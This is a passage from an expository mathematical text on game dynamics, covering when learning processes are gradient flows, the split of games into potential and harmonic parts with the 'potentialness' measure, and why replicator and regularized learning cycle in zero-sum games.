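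Both claims can fail when fitness depends on who else is in the population. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If y is the share of defectors, a defector's average payoff is 2 − y higher than a cooperator's, so defection spreads from any mixed starting point. The population's mean payoff is 3 − y − y², which falls from 3 to 1 as y rises from 0 to 1.

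The motion is still a Shahshahani gradient, because two strategies form no triangles that could violate the condition. The population climbs the function 2y − ½y² while its members' payoffs fall, so following a gradient does not imply that payoffs improve.

The claims fail in a different way in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, where the mean payoff stays at zero while the shares keep changing. Even when each type's fitness is fixed, mutation and recombination can lower the mean. A population that consists entirely of the fittest type loses mean fitness as soon as mutants appear. Recombination can also lower it by separating variants of different genes that work well only together.

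### Choosing the metric after seeing the motion

So far, we have fixed the metric first and then checked whether the flow is a gradient under it. Shoji and colleagues instead start with a given update and loss L, and look for a metric under which the update is gradient descent on L.

Write g for the update and d = −∇L for the Euclidean downhill direction. The update lowers the loss when g and d make an acute angle, so that d·g > 0. A suitable metric must be symmetric, positive definite and satisfy Mg = d, which is the same as g = −M⁻¹∇L. Shoji and colleagues use

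M = ddᵀ/(d·g) + Σuᵢuᵢᵀ,

where the vectors uᵢ span all the directions perpendicular to g. Multiplying by g removes every uᵢ term and leaves d, as required. For any nonzero vector v, vᵀMv equals (d·v)²/(d·g) + Σ(uᵢ·v)², a sum of terms that are never negative. They could all be zero only if v were parallel to g and perpendicular to d, which d·g > 0 rules out. Shoji and colleagues also prove that every valid metric has this form.

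Some of these metrics distort space more than others. The condition number of M, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, measures the distortion. Steps of length 1 form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions, and the condition number is the square of the ratio between its longest and shortest axes. If ψ is the angle between g and d, the smallest condition number that any valid metric can have is

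(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|).

It is 1 when the update points straight downhill and goes to infinity as the update turns sideways.

For the linear spiral x′ = −ax − wy, y′ = wx − ay, with a = 1, w = 3 and L = ½r², the angle ψ between the update and the Euclidean downhill direction has tangent w/a = 3. Then |sin ψ| = 3/√10, or about 0.949, and the metric's minimum condition number is about 38. At that minimum, the metric's unit ellipse is about six times as long as it is wide. With w = 10, the minimum would be about 402. Because the minimum depends only on ψ, it adds no information beyond the size of that angle.

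A high condition number alone is not enough reason to reject a metric. At shares of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%, the Shahshahani metric on the triangle has a condition number of about 33, close to the 38 for the spiral's metric. But the Shahshahani metric depends only on the shares, so it is the same for every game, whereas the spiral's metric is built from the spiral's velocity.

For updates of finite size, the same result holds if each step lowers the loss and is small enough. If the loss is convex, like ½r², every step that lowers it is small enough. A step of size h along the spiral multiplies r² by (1 − h)² + 9h², which is below 1 only when h is less than 0.2. With larger steps the loss rises, and no metric makes the update a descent on it.

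### Strict Lyapunov functions and metrics

Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) proved, in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, that if a continuous vector field has a continuously differentiable strict Lyapunov function L, its flow is the gradient flow of L in some metric. The theorem guarantees this metric only on the set of non-equilibrium states.

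Bárta's *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* repeats the construction and extends it to infinitely many dimensions. The construction can start from any metric. At a non-equilibrium state, L is falling, so the velocity is not tangent to the level set of L. Every vector is therefore the sum of a part along the velocity and a part along the level set. The new metric keeps the old lengths within the level set, makes the velocity perpendicular to it, and sets the squared length of the velocity equal to the rate at which L falls. Steepest descent is always perpendicular to the level sets, and the length condition fixes its speed, so the flow is steepest descent on L in the new metric. Different starting metrics generally give different new metrics.

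An earlier paper, *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, goes further and writes systems with a Lyapunov function or a conserved quantity as a matrix times the gradient of a function. The spiral's velocity, for example, is −P∇L, where P has rows (a, w) and (−w, a) and L is again ½r². P is constant and smooth, but it is not symmetric, so it does not define a metric. When a = 0, P is antisymmetric and L never changes, so the process circles forever. If any matrix were allowed, even this motion would count as following a gradient.

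### What the gradient label still excludes

A metric that makes a learning rule natural gradient descent on a loss L exists exactly when the rule lowers L. If we may choose the metric after seeing the rule, then calling the rule "natural gradient descent on L" means only that it lowers L. The phrase suggests a mechanism that computes a slope and follows it, but a falling loss is not evidence of one. Shoji and colleagues take their result as support for the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning, but the mathematics supports only a weaker claim.

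If the metric can be chosen freely, the motion also doesn't determine a unique objective. The spiral with a = 1 and w = 3 lowers x² + y², but it also lowers x² + 1.5y², which changes at the rate −2x² + 3xy − 3y². This rate is negative everywhere except at the origin. At every other point, the spiral is steepest descent on either function, with a different metric for each.

The label is still not empty, because some flows are not gradients even when we may choose the metric.

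A flow with closed or recurrent orbits is not a gradient flow under any metric. Every gradient flow has a strict Lyapunov function L, which falls along any trajectory that is not at rest, so the trajectory cannot form a closed orbit. Once L has fallen by some amount δ, it stays at least δ below its starting value, so if L is continuous, the trajectory cannot come arbitrarily close to its starting point again. Legacci and colleagues prove that motion in harmonic games is recurrent, so it cannot be a gradient flow under any metric.

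Complex eigenvalues rule out any metric that is continuous at the equilibrium, and hence any smooth one. Let J be the Jacobian at the equilibrium, H the matrix of second derivatives of L, and G the value of the metric there. For a small displacement ξ the velocity is approximately Jξ and the gradient of L is approximately Hξ. The equation Mx′ = −∇L then requires GJ = −H, so

J = −G⁻¹H.

This matrix has the same eigenvalues as −G^(−½)HG^(−½), which is symmetric, so they are all real. Bárta uses this argument to show that if J is invertible and has a complex eigenvalue, no metric around the equilibrium makes the flow a gradient flow of a twice continuously differentiable Lyapunov function.

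One of Bárta's examples, x′ = −y, y′ = 2x − 2y, describes a weight on a spring with friction. Its eigenvalues are −1 ± i. The mechanical energy, proportional to 2x² + y², is not a strict Lyapunov function, because friction removes no energy at the instant the weight reverses direction. Subtracting a small multiple of xy makes it strict. The spring is therefore a gradient system everywhere except at equilibrium, and Bárta's theorem shows that no choice of Lyapunov function or metric can extend this to the equilibrium.

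### Why the spiral's metric has no limit at the origin

In the linear spiral with a = 1, w = 3 and L = ½r², steps from each point can be measured radially, away from the origin, and sideways, in the direction of turning. In these directions, the metric with the smallest condition number that makes the flow gradient descent on L has rows (1.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1). This matrix is the same at every point except the origin, but the directions it refers to turn as the state moves around.

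On the x-axis, a small step ε in the x direction is radial and has squared length 1.9ε². On the y-axis, the same step is tangential and has squared length 0.1ε². Because these values differ and stay constant as the point approaches the origin along each axis, the metric has no limit there.

No other metric for this L extends continuously to the origin either. At each point, the condition Mg = d leaves only the sideways entry m free and requires the off-diagonal entry to be 3m. In fixed x and y coordinates, the off-diagonal entry is 3m on the positive x-axis but −3m on the positive y-axis. These values can approach a common limit at the origin only if m goes to zero there. Sideways steps at the origin would then have zero length, but a metric must give every nonzero step a positive length.

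If a metric has a limit at the origin, it acts there like a fixed inner product. With a strict Lyapunov function, a gradient flow under a fixed inner product always has some lines along which the linearised motion runs straight into the origin. A spiral has no such lines, so a metric that makes it a gradient flow cannot have a limit at the origin.

### Conditions for a metric that includes the equilibrium

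J must have real eigenvalues and also be diagonalisable, because −G⁻¹H always has a full set of independent eigenvectors. The non-normal field x′ = −x + 4y, y′ = −y has only one line of eigenvectors, so it is not a gradient in any metric that is continuous at the origin.

Changing the second equation to y′ = −2y gives eigenvalues −1 and −2 and two independent eigenvectors. The field is still not a Euclidean gradient in x and y. But with p = x + 4y and q = y, the equations become p′ = −p and q′ = −2q, which is steepest descent on ½p² + q² under the Euclidean metric in p and q. This metric is also constant in the original coordinates, but the x and y axes are not perpendicular under it.

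Dietert (2014), in *Characterisation of gradient flows on finite state Markov chains*, proved the corresponding result for continuous-time Markov chains, which jump at random between a finite number of states. The state probabilities follow a linear equation and, if the chain can get from any state to any other, converge to a stationary distribution. These probabilities follow a gradient flow in some continuously differentiable metric if and only if the matrix of jump rates is diagonalisable with real eigenvalues. *Gradient flows for bounded linear evolution equations* (2021) extends the theorem to a class of infinite-dimensional equations.

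Dietert's other result concerns the relative entropy Σμᵢ ln(μᵢ/πᵢ), which compares the current probabilities μᵢ with the stationary ones πᵢ. The relative entropy falls in every such chain, but Dietert showed that a chain follows the relative entropy's gradient only if it satisfies detailed balance. Jan Maas had already shown that detailed balance is enough.

A system with three states in a ring jumps clockwise at rate p and anticlockwise at rate q. The nonzero eigenvalues are −(3/2)(p + q) ± i(√3/2)(p − q). The relative entropy falls for every positive p and q, but the flow is a gradient in a smooth metric only when p = q. Any net circulation of probability around the ring prevents the flow from being a gradient, even though the probabilities converge.

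Bárta, Chill and Fašangová left open the general question of when the metric can also be defined at the equilibria. *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional* (Brooks and Maas, 2022) answered it. For a function whose only critical point is a minimum where H is positive definite, a smooth metric exists if and only if the function decreases along the flow everywhere else, the field vanishes at the minimum, and −HJ is symmetric and positive definite there. The proof assumes that the field and the function's derivative have convergent power series near the minimum. If they are less smooth, the same conditions give a correspondingly less smooth metric.

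Checking whether HJ is symmetric tests one proposed objective. For the spiral, L = ½r² fails this test because H is the identity, so HJ equals J, which is not symmetric. Dietert also shows that, for a given function, the metric is uniquely determined at the equilibrium but, in two or more dimensions, not elsewhere.

### From a fixed metric to improvement on average

Shoji and colleagues also count a learning rule as effective if the loss is lower at the end of some period m than at the start, even if it rises in between. They replace the loss with its average over the next m units of time, which falls continuously, and apply their construction to that average. They test this on feedback alignment, a training method that sends errors backward through fixed random connections, and find that the average loss falls although the loss at individual steps does not always fall. The average depends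 on where the rule will take the state next, so the rule helps define the objective as well as the metric.

Claims that a process follows a gradient or improves something can therefore be ranked from strongest to weakest:

1. The process is the gradient flow of L in a metric fixed beforehand. A single chooser's replicator dynamics meets this standard, with mean payoff as the function it climbs and the Shahshahani metric. Rock-paper-scissors does not.
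2. The process is the gradient flow of L in some metric that is smooth at the equilibria too. A Markov chain with detailed balance meets this standard, with relative entropy as L. Near an equilibrium where H is invertible, the claim rules out oscillation.
3. L is a strict Lyapunov function, or equivalently the process is its gradient flow in some metric away from the equilibria. Inward spirals and springs with friction qualify. Closed and recurrent orbits do not.
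4. L is lower after each period of some fixed length, though it may rise in between. Closed and recurrent orbits still fail, because the average of L over the next period would have to keep falling as the state returned to where it started.

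## Splitting a game into potential and harmonic parts

Whether a learning process follows a gradient depends on the game, the learning rule and the metric. But the game's payoffs alone are enough to tell whether a single function accounts for every player's incentives. If none does, the incentives split into a part that one function accounts for and a remainder that circulates.

### Potential games

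Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games in 1996. A potential game has a single function φ on action profiles, where an action profile is a choice of one action by each player. Whenever one player switches actions and the others do not, the change in φ equals the change in that player's payoff.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an example of a potential game. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Let φ be 0 when both cooperate, 2 when exactly one player defects and 3 when both defect. Whenever one player switches action, φ changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. φ is largest at mutual defection, where the players' total payoff is lowest.

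No player can gain by switching away from the profile where φ is largest, so every finite potential game has a pure equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. If players take turns making switches that raise their own payoffs, φ rises with each switch. Because there are only finitely many profiles, the switching must stop, and it can only stop at a pure equilibrium.

Since φ has one value at each profile, the gains along any closed path of switches must sum to zero. Monderer and Shapley showed that it is enough to check four-step paths, in which one player switches, then another, and then each switches back in the same order.

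To see why, suppose that all these four-step sums are zero. Then we can swap two consecutive switches by different players without changing the total gain. This lets us rearrange any closed path so that one player makes all their switches, then the next player does, and so on. Each player ends on the action they started with while nobody else moves, so their gains sum to zero. The total gain from a reference profile to any other is therefore the same along every path, and this total is φ.

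This test is the finite version of the symmetry test for Jacobians. The sum around a four-step path compares how much each player's switch changes the other's gain from switching.

### Decomposing a two-by-two game

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) represents a game as a graph. Each node is an action profile, and an edge joins two profiles that differ in only one player's action. The number on each edge is what that player gains by switching, and its sign reverses in the opposite direction. These numbers form a flow on the graph.

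Suppose Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right, with these payoffs (Row's first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |

A loop around the square starts at (Top, Left). Row gains 3 by switching to Bottom, and Column gains 1 by switching to Right. Row then gains 2 by returning to Top, and Column loses 2 by returning to Left. These changes sum to 4 rather than 0, so this is not a potential game.

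The closest flow that comes from a potential is the set of four numbers that sum to zero and have the smallest total squared difference from the actual gains. We find it by subtracting the mean gain, 1, from the gain on each edge. The potential part is 2, 0, 1, −3, and the harmonic part is a circulation of 1 on every edge. The two parts are perpendicular because 2 + 0 + 1 − 3 = 0, so their squared sizes add up to that of the actual gains, 14 + 4 = 18.

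We recover the potential φ by setting it to 0 at (Top, Left) and adding the potential gains in order. This gives 2 at (Bottom, Left), 2 at (Bottom, Right) and 3 at (Top, Right), and the last edge brings φ back to 0. The maximum is at (Top, Right), which is also the only pure equilibrium of the original game, since either player would lose 2 by switching.

The game still has a pure equilibrium because the harmonic part is small enough. If we multiply the harmonic part by c, the gains become 2 + c, c, 1 + c and c − 3. When c is greater than 3, all four are positive, so at every profile some player gains by moving to the next profile around the square, and there is no pure equilibrium.

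In larger games each edge belongs to many cycles, so subtracting one mean is not enough. The least-squares solution instead chooses φ so that, at each profile, the gains from all deviations have the same total under φ as in the game. At (Top, Left), for example, the two deviations gain 3 and 2 in the game and 2 and 3 under φ, so both totals are 5. The remaining flow therefore sums to zero at every profile, which is the definition of a harmonic game.

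The general theorem for flows on graphs includes a third component, which circulates around triangles. Games don't have this component, because a triangle in the game graph consists of three actions of the same player, and that player's gains cancel around it.

The flow leaves out any part of a player's payoff that their own action doesn't affect. For example, adding 1 to Row's payoffs whenever Column plays Left doesn't change Row's gains from switching actions. This non-strategic part is each player's average payoff over their own actions, with the other player's action held fixed. The full decomposition of the payoffs is as follows.

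| Profile | Game | Potential part | Harmonic part | Non-strategic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 0, 0 | −1, −1.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 1 |
| Bottom, Left | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Bottom, Right | 0, 1 | −0.5, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
| Top, Right | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, 1 |

The harmonic part is Matching Pennies with a stake of one half. The non-strategic part does not change the equilibria, but it does change the players' payoffs at them.

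Candogan and colleagues describe the potential part as the players' common interest and the harmonic part as their conflict. These descriptions can mislead if we take either part to show what the players want. In one of their examples, a driver loses 2 for each of two other drivers who use the same road, while the other two don't care where the first drives. The potential part splits this incentive equally, so the first driver gains 1 by avoiding each of the others, and each of them gains 1 by avoiding the first. The harmonic part adds 1 to the first driver's gain from avoiding each of the others and subtracts 1 from their gain from avoiding the first. The decomposition therefore represents a one-sided interest as half common interest and half conflict.

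### Learning in harmonic games

In a potential game, the players' joint replicator dynamics follow the steepest ascent of the expected value of φ in the Shahshahani metric. In a harmonic game, the gains from deviating from a pure action profile sum to zero. None of these gains is positive at a pure equilibrium, so they must all be zero. This requires exact ties, so almost all harmonic games have no pure equilibrium. Every harmonic game does have a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses all their actions with equal probability.

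To see how learning behaves, let S be the sum, over all players and their actions, of each action's payoff minus that player's average payoff. In a harmonic game, S is zero at every pure profile by definition. It is also zero at every mixed profile, because its value there is an average of its values at pure profiles.

Under the replicator equation, each term of S is the rate of change of the logarithm of an action's probability. The sum of these logarithms therefore stays constant, and so does the product of all the players' action probabilities. In the harmonic part of the example, if Row plays Bottom with probability x and Column plays Right with probability y, this product is x(1 − x)y(1 − y). The corresponding conserved product in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors is x₁x₂x₃.

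Legacci and colleagues proved three results about harmonic games under these dynamics:

- A game is harmonic if and only if it is incompressible, meaning that the replicator field has zero divergence in the Shahshahani metric.
- Every such game has a conserved quantity.
- Play is Poincaré recurrent, so almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often.

They find it surprising that incompressibility comes with a conserved quantity, because neither property usually implies the other. Here, the Shahshahani divergence of the replicator field is ½S and the logarithm of the product of probabilities changes at the rate S, so the field is incompressible exactly when the product is conserved.

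Recurrence follows because the dynamics preserve volume. The set of mixed strategies has finite volume in the Shahshahani metric, and a patch of starting states keeps its volume as it moves, so it must eventually run out of new space and overlap places it has already been. In small games, such as those with two players who have two actions each, the orbits close.

These results hold only in continuous time. If the replicator equation runs in discrete steps, the product of probabilities falls instead of staying constant, and play drifts toward the edges of the strategy space, as it does in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors.

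### Weighted harmonic games and zero-sum games

Matching Pennies is both harmonic and zero-sum, so the two classes are easy to confuse. To compare them, we remove the non-strategic part, so that each player's payoffs sum to zero over their own actions. If player i has hᵢ actions, the total gain from that player's deviations at a profile is then −hᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is their payoff there. The game is harmonic exactly when Σhᵢuᵢ = 0 at every profile.

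If all players in a harmonic game have the same number of actions, their payoffs must sum to zero once non-strategic terms are removed. If player 1 has three actions and player 2 has two, the condition is 3u₁ + 2u₂ = 0, so one player's gain does not equal the other's loss. With the non-strategic terms included, the payoffs can sum to something other than zero even when the players have the same number of actions.

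A zero-sum game can even be a potential game. Suppose Column pays 1 to Row whenever Row plays Top and nothing otherwise. The gains around the square are −1, 0, 1 and 0, which sum to zero. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum whatever the stakes of its three pairings, but Candogan and colleagues show that it has a potential part unless those stakes are equal.

Joseph Abdou and colleagues, among others, later proposed weighted versions of the decomposition. In a weighted harmonic game, each action has a positive weight, and we multiply the gain from deviating to an action by that action's weight before summing the gains. The argument about S still holds. The mixed equilibrium now has probabilities proportional to the weights, and the conserved quantity is the weighted sum of the logarithms of the probabilities.

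A two-by-two game with gains of 5, 1, 1 and 1 around the square has, without weights, a potential part of 3, −1, −1, −1 and a harmonic part of 2 on each edge. But if Right has weight 5 and the other three actions have weight 1, the weighted gains cancel at every profile. At (Top, Left), for instance, Row gains 5 by switching to Bottom, and Column loses 1 by switching to Right, a loss that is multiplied by Right's weight of 5. The game is therefore weighted harmonic, so its replicator orbits are closed even though its unweighted potential part is sizeable.

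The same is true of every two-by-two game whose four gains are all positive in one direction around the square. A potential part in the unweighted decomposition therefore does not guarantee that the players will eventually come to rest.

### Potentialness

In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) reduce the decomposition to one number, potentialness, which is the size of the potential part divided by the sum of the sizes of both parts. The size of a flow is the square root of the sum of its squared gains. Potentialness is 1 for a potential game and 0 for a harmonic game. For the example above with gains 3, 1, 2, −2, potentialness is √14/(√14 + 2), or about 0.65.

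They calculated potentialness for several standard games and ran entropic mirror descent, a learning algorithm, on them. At every step, the algorithm multiplies each action's probability by an exponential function of that action's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

| Game | Potentialness | Pure equilibrium | Learning converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 0.00 | no | no |
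| Shapley's game | 0.36 | no | no |
| Jordan's game, random parameters | 0.00 to 0.50 | no | no |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.94 | yes | yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | yes | yes |

The numbers depend on the exact payoffs. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to go out together but prefer different events. Candogan and colleagues use a version in which the pair get 3 and 2 at one event, 2 and 3 at the other, and nothing if they go separately. The gains around its square are −3, 3, −2 and 2, which sum to zero, so it is a potential game with a potentialness of 1.

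Potentialness also depends on the units used for each player's payoffs. If we double one player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game's potentialness falls from 1 to 0.91, although neither player's preferences have changed.

Bichler and colleagues also generated a million random games for each combination of numbers of players and actions, with each payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Games with higher potentialness were more likely to have a strict pure equilibrium, in which any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. Among the games that had one, those with higher potentialness were more likely to converge. Convergence was rare below a potentialness of about 0.4 and usual above 0.6.

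Each run started with equal probabilities on all actions and lasted up to 2,000 steps. Random starting points gave the same overall pattern, but games with similar potentialness differed widely in how often they converged. Potentialness therefore predicts averages over many games better than it predicts the outcome of a single game.

For two-by-two games, we can derive the link between potentialness and pure equilibria. Such a game lacks a pure equilibrium exactly when all four gains around the square have the same sign. If we go around in the direction that makes the harmonic circulation c positive, and scale the payoffs so that the lowest potential gain is −1, a pure equilibrium exists if and only if c is at most 1. The size of the potential part then lies between √(4/3), when its other three gains are all 1/3, and √12, when they are 3, −1 and −1. The harmonic part has size 2c, so every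 two-by-two game with potentialness above 0.634 has a pure equilibrium, and no game below 0.366 has one.

Between these limits, whether a pure equilibrium exists depends on how the gains are arranged. The game with gains 5, 1, 1, 1 has a potentialness of 0.46 and no pure equilibrium. If we reverse the sign of its potential part and keep the harmonic part, the gains become −1, 3, 3, 3. The potentialness is still 0.46, but (Top, Left) is now a strict pure equilibrium. No measure based only on the sizes of the two parts can distinguish these games.

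### Potentialness in larger games

Bichler and colleagues found that average potentialness falls, and varies less, as random games get larger. The dimension counts of Candogan and colleagues explain this. Without the non-strategic part, two-by-two games have three potential dimensions and one harmonic dimension. Games with four players and seven actions each have 2,400 potential dimensions and 5,832 harmonic ones. If the payoffs are independent and all players have the same number of actions, the expected squared size of each part is proportional to its number of dimensions. Potentialness in the four-player games should therefore be close to √2400/(√2400 + √5832), or about 0.39.

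As the number of players grows, this estimate goes to zero, but the probability that a random game has a pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as Yosef Rinott and Marco Scarsini showed in 2000. Low potentialness is therefore strong evidence against a pure equilibrium in a two-by-two game but not in a game with many players, so a cut-off such as 0.4 does not carry over from one size of game to another.

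### Auctions

Games from economics have more structure than random ones. Bichler and colleagues studied games between two bidders who know each other's valuations. They found that potentialness was lowest in the all-pay auction, where everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins. It was higher in first-price and second-price auctions, and in Tullock contests, where the chance of winning is proportional to the bid. Learning converged in the other three games but not in the all-pay auction, which has no pure equilibrium.

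First-price and second-price auctions have identical harmonic parts. They differ in what the winner pays, but the highest bidder wins in both. Bichler and colleagues conclude that the auction's strategic difficulty comes from this allocation rule.

They also mixed the potential and harmonic parts of each economic game in different proportions. Each game had its own threshold of potentialness above which learning converged, and a strict pure equilibrium appeared at the same threshold. In this experiment, then, potentialness predicted convergence no better than a direct search for pure equilibria would have. It is more useful for the random games, where it helps predict whether learning will reach an equilibrium when one exists.

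When each bidder knows only their own valuation, potentialness rises with the number of possible valuations. With two or four possible valuations, even the all-pay auction gained a pure equilibrium, and learning converged to it. The experiment covered only small cases, with two bidders, four possible bids and at most four valuations.

### Do the two parts predict which algorithm works?

Sun, Ma and Mguni (2026), in *On the Geometry of Games and their Solvers*, used 35,804 two-player games to study whether a game's structure can be used to predict which algorithm will solve it fastest. They trained a neural network to choose a mixture of standard learning rules for each game. The network's inputs were the payoffs and five summary measures, including the sizes of the potential and harmonic parts. They scored each run by adding up how much the players could still gain by deviating throughout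 the run, so lower scores are better.

The network scored about 0.033 with all its inputs, 0.035 without the summary measures, and 0.055 without the payoffs. Feeding the five measures directly to the part of the network that chooses the mixture gave 0.047. Sun and colleagues conclude that decomposition coordinates alone are not enough to predict how algorithms behave.

The two-by-two games with equal potentialness support this conclusion, but the network scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Always using simple gradient learning scored 0.036, and a network could have matched that by ignoring its inputs. The networks' worse scores of 0.047 and 0.055 must therefore partly reflect poor training. The measures still have some use, since different algorithms performed best in different regions when Sun and colleagues plotted the games by the sizes of their potential and harmonic parts.

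### A harmonic part that payoff design cannot remove

Engineers who design multi-agent systems often replace the actual game with the nearest potential game. *Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) calculates what this replacement leaves out when vehicles choose priority levels at an intersection without signals. The vehicle with the highest level goes first, a fixed rule breaks ties, and each vehicle loses 1 for every conflicting vehicle that goes before it.

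In the smallest case, vehicles A and B can each choose a low or a high level, and A wins ties. Starting with both low, B gains 1 by raising its level, and A then gains 1 by raising its own. B and then A can return to low, each with a gain of 0. The mean of these four gains is ½, so the harmonic part is ½ on each move and the potential part is ½, ½, −½, −½. Each part accounts for half of the sum of the squared gains.

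With more vehicles, the squared size of the harmonic part is proportional to the number of conflicts, and that of the potential part to the number of conflicts plus the number of pairs of conflicts that share a vehicle. In an eight-vehicle example with 16 conflicts and 48 such pairs, the harmonic share is 16/(16 + 64), or one fifth. More generally, the harmonic share is at least 1/(d + 1), where d is the largest number of conflicts for any one vehicle. Under Bichler and colleagues' measure, which uses sizes rather than squared sizes, the eight-vehicle game has a potentialness of 0.67.

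Lin and colleagues then asked whether a different payoff could remove the harmonic part. Suppose all N vehicles conflict with each other, there are at least three priority levels, and a fixed vehicle order breaks ties. If a vehicle's payoff depends only on its place in the queue and is not constant, the harmonic share is at least 1/N. Only payoffs that change by the same amount with each place reach this minimum. This bound limits how closely a potential game can approximate the incentives and does not measure how well the traffic flows.

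Lin and colleagues prove that if vehicles prefer to go earlier and only make switches that raise their payoffs, every sequence of switches ends, so the harmonic part does not make them cycle. Some function therefore rises with every improving switch, such as minus the length of the longest sequence of improving switches still available. But no function rises by exactly the vehicle's gain at every switch, because the game is not a potential game. Similarly, a spiral can have a Lyapunov function but no potential.

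The harmonic part does affect vehicles that choose with some randomness. In log-linear learning, one vehicle at a time revises its level and chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is its payoff and β measures how strongly it responds to payoffs. When β is small, the long-run frequency of each profile is, to first order in β, what it would be if all the vehicles shared the potential as their objective. But the transitions between profiles have a net circulation proportional to the harmonic part, which breaks detailed balance. An observer who counted only how often each profile occurred could therefore mistake the vehicles for a team with one objective, but could detect the circulation by also recording the order of the profiles.

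## Why learners in zero-sum games cycle, and what they still achieve

Replicator play never settles in harmonic games or in many non-harmonic zero-sum games. In those zero-sum games, the replicator equation is one of a family of learning rules that circle the equilibrium. A player who uses one of these rules still earns almost as much as the best fixed action would have, and the players' average strategies approach equilibrium even though their actual strategies do not.

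### Exponential weights and follow-the-regularized-leader

A player who uses exponential weights keeps a score yᵢ for each action, equal to the total payoff the action would have earned so far, and chooses action i with probability xᵢ proportional to e^(yᵢ). In continuous time, the logarithm of xᵢ/xⱼ then changes at a rate equal to the payoff of action i minus that of action j. The replicator equation has the same property, so the two rules coincide. The discrete version, multiplicative weights, is the entropic mirror descent that Bichler and colleagues ran. It multiplies each action's weight by e^(hvᵢ), where vᵢ is the action's current payoff and h is the step size.

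Exponential weights belongs to a family called follow-the-regularized-leader. At each moment the player picks the mixed strategy x that maximizes Σyᵢxᵢ − R(x). The first term favours the action with the highest total payoff so far, and the convex penalty R, called the regularizer, discourages the player from putting all the probability on it. Setting R = Σxᵢ ln xᵢ gives exponential weights, while R = ½Σxᵢ² gives a rule that can stop playing an action entirely and return to it later.

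### The conserved quantity in Matching Pennies

Let Row win 1 if the coins match and lose 1 if they differ, and let x and y be the probabilities that Row and Column show heads. Row's expected payoff is (2x − 1)(2y − 1), and the replicator equations are

x′ = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)
y′ = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence Σpᵢ ln(pᵢ/xᵢ) measures how far a strategy x is from a fixed strategy p. It is zero when they are equal and goes to infinity as x abandons an action that p uses. For the equilibrium p = (½, ½), Row's divergence is −½ ln[4x(1 − x)], which changes at the rate

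−½(1 − 2x)(4y − 2) = (2x − 1)(2y − 1).

Each player's divergence from equilibrium changes at a rate equal to that player's payoff, so the winning player moves away from equilibrium exactly as fast as the losing player approaches it. The sum of the two divergences is therefore constant, which is equivalent to Matching Pennies conserving the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y).

In any game, a player's divergence from p changes at a rate equal to the player's current payoff minus what p would earn against the opponent's current strategy. Suppose a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, and let p be each player's strategy in that equilibrium. The players' current payoffs sum to zero. Row's equilibrium strategy must leave Column indifferent between all actions, so it earns the same amount v whatever Column does. Likewise, Column's equilibrium strategy earns −v whatever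 Row does. These two amounts also sum to zero, so the sum of the divergences is again constant.

### The recurrence proof

In larger games, one conserved quantity still allows complicated motion. Georgios Piliouras and Jeff Shamma proved in 2014 that replicator play in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium is still Poincaré recurrent. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017), Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras extended the result to the follow-the-regularized-leader family. Their proof tracks the differences between the scores of each player's strategies instead of the strategies' probabilities.

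An action's payoff depends only on the opponent's strategy, so the rate of change of a player's score differences does not depend on those differences. Every diagonal entry of the Jacobian is therefore zero. This makes the divergence of the vector field zero, so a set of starting scores keeps its volume as the scores evolve.

In zero-sum games, as in harmonic games, recurrence follows from constant volume once we know that each trajectory stays in a bounded region. Otherwise, the scores could diverge while the strategies converged to the edge. The conserved quantity keeps each trajectory bounded because it would grow without limit if any score difference did.

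The proof still works if the payoffs are rescaled, and it also covers networks of players who each play zero-sum games with their neighbours. If the two players use different regularizers, the proof works with a different function in place of the sum of divergences. Because these flows are recurrent, none of them is a gradient flow in any metric.

If the game has no fully mixed equilibrium, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep moving among the rest. They converge to a single point only if the game has a unique equilibrium and it is pure.

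A recurrent trajectory can also be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated replicator learning between two separate players of rock-paper-scissors. This state has four independent probabilities, whereas a single population has two, too few for chaos in continuous time. In their zero-sum version, a tie gives ε to one player and −ε to the other. At ε = 0 the trajectories were regular. For positive ε, the paper lists growth rates for five starting points, of which three gave chaos at ε = 0.25 and four at ε = 0.5. In the most chaotic cases, the gap between neighbouring trajectories grew by a factor of e about every 20 time units at ε = 0.25 and every 16 at ε = 0.5. Chaotic and regular trajectories lay arbitrarily close together, so nobody could tell in advance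 which kind a typical starting point would produce.

### Discrete steps

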